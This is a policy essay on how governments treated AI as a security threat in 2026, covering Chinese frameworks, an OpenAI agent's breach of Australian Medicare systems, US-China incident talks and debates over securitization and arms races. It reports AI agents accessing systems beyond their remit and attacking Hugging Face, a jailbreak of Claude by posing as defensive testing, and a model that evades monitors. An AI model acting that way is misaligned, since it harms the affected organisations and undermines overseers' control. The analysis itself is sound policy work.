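The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials never had to choose between the two terms, as Britain did in 2025. In September 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Apart from the mention of self-awareness, this is close to Yoshua Bengio's argument about self-preservation. The 2025 revision added a principle about preventing loss of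 control and warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

Xi Jinping made the same point publicly at the White House in September 2026, saying that people must keep AI development "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, now includes AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. Under separate rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four. These rules apply to organisations whose own networks are affected, so they don't clearly require a developer to report that its model has attacked someone else's network.

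The safety frameworks are nonbinding guidance. China's binding 2023 rules for public chatbots require a security assessment that gives considerable weight to political content. The ARTEX attacks showed that some Chinese models still lack strong safeguards against misuse, despite official concern.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting data on public health accessed three Australian government websites and some private files about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI didn't detect this until August and told the government in September by emailing a low-level public inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive a week before the email arrived. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's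 office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI says the agent saw no patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor, but it exposed a gap in the law. HeadTopics reports that the agent hadn't broken any current law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants criminal law to account for what AI systems do, so that a company can't escape blame by saying it "did not know the computer was loaded".

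An Australian parliamentary committee of both main parties, set up in August, sent early advice to Prime Minister Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that the committee asked the government to monitor the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons.

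Experts inside a company could learn of a problem before its managers decided whether to disclose it. The condition on training is weaker because it gives Australia no power over an American company that trains its models in the United States.

Australia's rapid review made 18 recommendations, which Albanese published on 10 November and accepted in full. The review itself remains secret. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and describes a new criminal offence, failing to prevent harm by an AI system, as one option under study. Some news reports described both measures as already settled.

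Albanese has gone further on incident reporting, which he said would be required by national standards due by the end of 2026. The government also plans a regulator that can test models, including open ones, and punish companies, with legislation to follow in 2027. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This is a sensible concession, because companies that expect a fine for every incident they find have a reason to search less thoroughly.

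OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They now decide for themselves whether to disclose a breach, so a company that discloses one looks worse than a rival that doesn't. Requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

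China and the United States can't regulate each other's companies, so they have to negotiate. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The American statement uses "super intelligence" instead of AI and says the next exchange will happen "by November", while the Chinese one says "in November".

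The channel between the US and China is meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

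InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. Specialists disagree about the threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country as one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

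A breach like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's lower threshold but not Chan's higher one. A low threshold would catch problems while they were small, but it would also require each government to tell its main rival about its companies' failures, and perhaps about how it detected them. Triolo says the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. With a high threshold, governments might not make the first call until patients were already dying and suspicion was at its worst.

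Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance their dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

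Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved. This may be the most important result of the talks, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released afterwards included it. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, and "involved" could mean anything from planning an operation to pressing a button.

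The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed a separate AI dialogue for 27 November, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it took place. The governments met their deadline if the Shenzhen meeting counts as the promised exchange, but they may have missed it if the promise meant a working session on AI risk.

The wider US-China relationship limits what such talks can achieve. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Gilad Abiri proposes a more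 ambitious agenda in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### The United Nations and the scientists' report

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks in September 2026. The briefing created no obligations, but the council can impose them. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The council could extend that approach to AI-assisted weapons without waiting for a treaty. But either the United States or China could veto such a resolution, and Trump's remark in Shenzhen suggests he would be hard to persuade.

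The General Assembly has no comparable power to bind countries. In 2025, it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on governing AI. Both cover only non-military uses, so they leave out the one subject on which Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed.

Governments also have a shared summary of the evidence in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The report noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons. It found that criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, but was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving at relevant ones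 such as working autonomously.

That last judgement came five months before the July attack. The attack doesn't overturn it, because the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. But a yearly report is a slow way to keep officials informed when AI abilities change this fast. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with very different policies accept the same evidence but doesn't commit any of them to act on it.

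### What each could have done in July

A testing agency like AISI is most useful before an attack. It might have caught the problem by giving OpenAI's research model impossible tasks and an apparent way out of its sandbox. But OpenAI would have had to volunteer the model, and AISI couldn't have ordered the company to act on the results.

The European Commission can compel a company to hand over records and correct its practices, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's code of practice, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took nine days to learn this in July, so a report could have met the five-day deadline and still arrived two weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.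 In the Australian case, the same rule would have shortened the wait between August and September, but not the period from June to August, when OpenAI didn't know. The independent experts that Australia's parliamentary committee wants inside companies might have shortened that earlier period, if they had access to the alerts and the skill to interpret them.

Governments can exchange messages through a diplomatic channel within minutes, but only about things they already know. Suppose the July agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face. Beijing would probably have called first, and American officials would have truthfully said they knew nothing about it, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents.

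## Does a security response reduce the danger or add to it?

Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and governments deal with them through ordinary measures such as speed limits and driving tests. A danger becomes a matter of national security only when somebody convinces a government that such measures are not enough. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this process, called securitization, in a 1998 book. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a nation, or of something else people value. Once an audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that people would normally reject. A claim that the audience rejects is only a "securitizing move".

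In this theory, security is a status that people give to a problem. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, Europe and China, describes security as "not an objective condition". Real threats can have this status too. A wartime government that persuades a city to black out its windows against approaching bombers has securitized air raids. The theory explains how people come to accept that something is a threat, but whether the threat is real depends on evidence about what models, hackers and pathogens can do.

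*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to advanced AI. "Low" AGI is a product that companies sell to the public under outside scrutiny. "High" AGI is a system that a state develops in secret for intelligence, war and its own survival. The two may use much the same technology, so governments and companies fight over which systems belong in which category. Max regards the American chip controls of October 2022 as a successful securitization because they turned a commercial product into a strategic one.

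Max expects that commercial AI will be hard to present as a security threat. People who work with a model every day know its limits, so talk of a threat to civilisation seems abstract to them. Few people have experience of a rival's secret military systems, so the public is less likely to dispute officials' claims about those. A government can also create this ignorance by classifying previously public research.

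The events of 2026 don't fit the prediction about commercial AI very well. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have worked on such models for years and are among the people most alarmed by them. Familiarity seems to ease people's fears only when what they see is reassuring. Max partly allows for this by saying that growing capabilities could validate a security framing regardless of people's earlier experience.

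Another reason the June letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline fits the theory badly is that it had no public audience. The Commerce Department used powers it believed it already had and didn't publish the letter. Officials with broad enough powers can act before persuading people.

### Racing to get there first

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as surpassing anything China had created. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as saying that the two countries were "neck and neck", but the commission was describing important new technologies in general, with the lead varying by technology,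 so the quote isn't evidence that China was close to AGI.

The recommended crash programme is meant to stop China from getting AGI first. It would do nothing about terrorists who use chatbots, and rushing it could make loss of control more likely. Still, people who warn about loss of control add to the case for racing when they describe how powerful AGI would be, because a general who believes them may conclude that his own country needs it.

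The law professor Gilad Abiri calls the policy that follows from this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government drops safety rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he rejects the three assumptions the policy depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down substantially, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

Abiri's evidence that leads don't last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. But a gap in test scores can also shrink because the test has become too easy for the leader. Even if rivals catch up within months, those months could matter more than they do now. If some measure of ability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead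 is a factor of eight. Abiri's argument is therefore much more convincing if AI keeps improving at about its current pace than if it suddenly speeds up.

He also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, as he acknowledges, and the effects of factory emissions rules may be a poor guide to the effects of rules on training runs. The Fable 5 episode is better evidence for his argument. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales under a government that had promised not to burden companies, and with a published rule it would at least have known what to avoid.

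Abiri is most persuasive on whether speed makes a country safer. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes biological attacks harder and barely reduces an AI company's lead. He accepts that AI creates serious security problems and wants stronger rules because of them, but he objects to treating a rival's progress as the only problem.

Specialists also disagree about whether speed is dangerous in itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess at each other's progress and may be wrong, and that a faster, more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but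 governments that believe they are racing for survival tend to classify their work.

James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that the winner of a race to AGI would gain as much as people fear. A nuclear-armed country could hide its weapons, use decoys and keep several ways to deliver a bomb, and its enemy could never rehearse a perfect first strike. Even a country with far better AI couldn't safely invade it. If Fearon is right, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable. Karl Mueller adds that a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could still start a war, because leaders act on what they believe. Strategists who describe AGI as a war-winning weapon therefore bear some responsibility for how a frightened government uses the idea.

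Calling something a security threat has also helped rivals cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. They negotiated because they thought their survival was at stake. Similarly, the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted China's help once they blamed a rogue AI instead of China. The effect of a security response depends largely on whether leaders see the threat as shared or see each other as the threat.

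Rivals can sign an agreement and still cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it. An AI agreement that neither side can verify could fail in the same way.

### Who gains from the alarm?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers and safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and of human extinction to get risky systems into military use. They also criticise these groups' use of engineering terms, which they think AI companies have borrowed without the strict standards behind them. One such term is "safety case", which in aviation or nuclear power means a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

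They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that engineers should measure a risk and that a democratic society should decide whether to accept it. During a real arms race, he suggested that nuclear power should never kill more than about one person in 10,000 a year, roughly the level of everyday risks people tolerate, and that designers should aim far lower.

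Hubinger puts the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. If the event killed everyone, each person's annual risk of dying from it would be about 100 times Starr's upper limit. Hubinger's figure is a guess, and Starr wanted measured risks, but an official who believed the figure and applied the limit would stop the technology rather than hurry it into the armed forces. Fear of extinction lowers standards only when people also argue that a rival will build the same technology anyway.

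The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports part of the criticism, because officials used a security argument to pressure the company over its safety limits. However, the pressure came from the government, and Anthropic resisted it.

Other critics think alarm is good for business. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *AI hype*, an opinion article in DT Next, objects to saying that the agents in the Hugging Face attack "went rogue", because the phrase blames the technology and excuses OpenAI's engineering. This complaint about the phrase is fair, because OpenAI's staff had decided not to stop an earlier run after an alert.

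Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the opposite suspicion, that industry leaders call for a slowdown so they can spend less on a race that nobody can win. A cynic can therefore find a selfish motive for anything a company says. People who resist restrictions have interests too. After the July attack, Nvidia set up the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has over 40 members and promotes open models as security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort. Jacob Helberg was a member of the commission that called for a new Manhattan Project. According to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the government.

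A more useful test is whether anyone without the same interest can check the claim. Hugging Face, the victim, confirmed the July break-in, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests. Suspicion is much more reasonable about Anthropic's finding that its research had sped up, because the company redacted the most important evidence and sold shares to the public in the same month the finding came out.

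If companies are self-interested, that is also a reason not to rely on their promises. Anthropic reworded its threshold for help with new biological weapons, apparently making it harder to reach, and under the September accord each company picks its own auditor. People who favour a security response can point out that a government with the power to inspect a company doesn't need to trust its motives.

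### Secrecy and concentrated power

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published on their website AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose three signs that a government's response to AI is extraordinary. The response restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal rulemaking process. The more of these signs apply, the better the justification should be.

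With the Fable 5 letter, officials acted on what hostile users might do, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and Congress had no part in it. Voluntary testing before release has these three features to a much lesser degree, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that mild restrictions will lead to harsh ones. They estimate that other developers can match the best models within months, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation has to keep extending its controls. It might start with chip exports, then restrict open-weight models, and end up licensing every release and deciding what researchers may publish. This escalation isn't inevitable, since governments license aircraft without controlling what engineers publish. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask anyone proposing such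 controls where they would stop.

The July attack showed that restricting models can hinder defenders. Platformer reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Wasil and colleagues explain that this problem is hard to avoid because many of the abilities that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. OpenAI's plan to give approved defenders a less restricted model could help, but a company under attack needs approval within minutes, even outside working hours.

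Security controls can also concentrate power. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that defending against an uncontrollable superintelligence would require central control of AI, which conflicts with protecting against people who misuse it, including governments, because that often means spreading AI more widely. It adds that a compromise could fail at both. Anthony Aguirre, who wants to stop the development of AGI altogether, replies that power is already concentrating without help from the state. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he warns that a few giant companies could absorb much of the economy and then take over governments, or be taken over by them.

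The best reply to the worry about state power is that governments already have much of it. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their safety tests, and the Commerce Department sent its letter without needing a new law. Intelligence agencies can already study foreign AI projects. Declining to call AI a security matter wouldn't remove any of these powers, but a law could limit them by setting a threshold, requiring published reasons and giving companies a quick way to go to court.

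Some secrecy would still be justified. It would be foolish to tell attackers about a flaw before anyone has fixed it, and Los Alamos scientists reasonably warn that models can learn from published descriptions of how defenders detect them. These reasons justify hiding particular facts for a time, but not hiding the rule a company has to obey.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a term that can include major technologies. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity, but he expects it to take decades to transform society because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from it. He and Kapoor acknowledge that criminals don't have to wait for those changes. Their argument about misuse depends on where defences work best.

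Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password. The criminal might use AI to read public profiles, choose targets and write persuasive emails. Each request looks innocent, and a model asked to write one email can't distinguish marketing from fraud. An email filter, a browser that blocks fake websites and a well-trained employee are better placed to stop the attack. For biological weapons, they would put the main defences where people buy materials. They call this approach resilience, and prefer it to nonproliferation, which tries to keep the technology from spreading.

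This argument is right that refusals are weak. The Chinese state group that used Claude against about 30 organisations got past its safeguards by claiming to be testing defences. But controls on the model can still help. Anthropic's classifiers limited one researcher, who was planning bird flu experiments, to its weakest models for weeks. Resilience also takes a long time to build where it matters most. A small water company can't replace its control equipment in the few months before a new hacking ability spreads.

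Their 2025 essay was less successful on loss of control. They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning one whose true probability might be zero. They compared it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also argued that an unsafe system would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be withdrawn for repair.

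The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during testing, before anyone had decided whether to deploy them. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had given too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

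They now want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do, and standards for how companies organise their safety work. They also want more investment in control, which means limiting and monitoring what a model can do instead of relying on its good behaviour, and they think extra money would achieve more there than in training models to behave better. They consider AI-assisted hacking an urgent risk and compare what may be coming to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled many of its computers. This brings them closer to people who call AI a security threat, although by "a security story" they mainly mean computer security, which doesn't require emergency powers.

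They add that most cybercriminals use fairly simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. Easier hacking may therefore increase crime less than one would expect. But the difficulty of making money doesn't deter saboteurs, such as whoever turned up the refrigerators in France.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their main prediction, that danger will grow gradually and visibly, has held up. They argue that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and that the agents were bad at hiding their traces. The behaviour did become public that early, which has given governments a chance to act. The poor hiding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the July agents rarely tried to hide from people, and OpenAI still took nine days to connect them with the attack.

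*AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay's argument wrong, any more than a company's wish to sell its products makes its warnings wrong. A more serious difficulty is that resilience and nonproliferation conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have open models, but attackers using ARTEX have mostly chosen models with few safeguards. The two sides want governments to do the same things on most other measures, such as patching, backups and screening DNA orders.

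### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who call for a Manhattan Project and people who call for arms control both compare AI to nuclear weapons, and both tend to choose the parts of nuclear history that support their case.

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and very few people have a legitimate use for weapons-grade material. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the techniques for building it are widely known. Aguirre argues that it does have one, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that the most powerful models need. Both are partly right, since chips are a bottleneck for training a leading model but much less of one for running a finished model. Chips also have many ordinary uses, so a government can't treat everyone who buys them as a suspect.

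**Verification.** AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology, where inspectors can weigh uranium and put seals on reactors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI's civilian and military versions are often identical, so checking what a data centre is doing could expose a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different, for instance through distinct hardware. This would help with armies that want to follow the rules, but it wouldn't show whether an unreleased commercial model was likely to attack somebody. Aguirre would instead limit the total computation used in AI, with security features in the chips. Computation is easier to measure, but countries would have to agree on the limit and trust the chips.

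The US government controlled the Manhattan Project from the start, but today's leading AI models belong to private companies that employ foreigners and answer to investors. Aguirre estimated in March 2025 that the people and money going into AI already equalled a dozen Manhattan Projects. A government that wanted its own AI project would have to outspend these companies or take them over, and either way it would need their engineers.

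Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons when the concern is accidents. They say no arms race developed over nuclear power because a country that runs a reactor badly suffers most from an accident. Recent AI accidents don't follow this pattern. OpenAI's agents damaged another company in July, and the agent that got into Australian government websites belonged to an American company. Reactor accidents can also harm other countries, as Chernobyl did in 1986. The comparison is still useful because it shows that governments can license and inspect a dangerous private industry for decades without making it part of the military.

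Stolen model weights are harder to recover than a stolen bomb because they can be copied. The thief can make as many more copies as he likes, and no inspector can collect them all afterwards. The owner still has the original, so he may not notice the theft, as the owner of a bomb would. Nuclear-style controls therefore make most sense before a model exists, when they apply to chips and large data centres, and while its weights are under guard. Once the weights are public, only the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend remain. If rivals do catch up within months, the value of the controls depends on what defenders get done in those months.

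### Restraint and acceleration in 2026

Warnings about AI led to some restraint in 2026. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both over safety concerns. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and his rivals agreed. The United States and China promised to tell each other about AI incidents.

Development continued anyway. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models by late November, and mentions a new partnership between OpenAI and NATO. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only a month after the planned release of the model it had shelved, and in some tests the new model evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra. The METR researchers at Anthropic found that progress there had sped up, in the same year that Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

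Different kinds of warning seem to have had different effects. Warnings about a specific fault in a model led companies or officials to hold that model back, usually for weeks. Warnings about China led to tighter chip controls and to arguments against regulation. General warnings about superintelligence mostly led to statements, studies and voluntary commitments. The warnings clearly didn't stop the race, but none of this proves that they sped it up, because competition and investors would have pushed companies to release new models anyway.

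On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This goes further than delaying one faulty model, since it would restrain companies whose models had passed their tests. Companies might need a government's permission to slow down together, because competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
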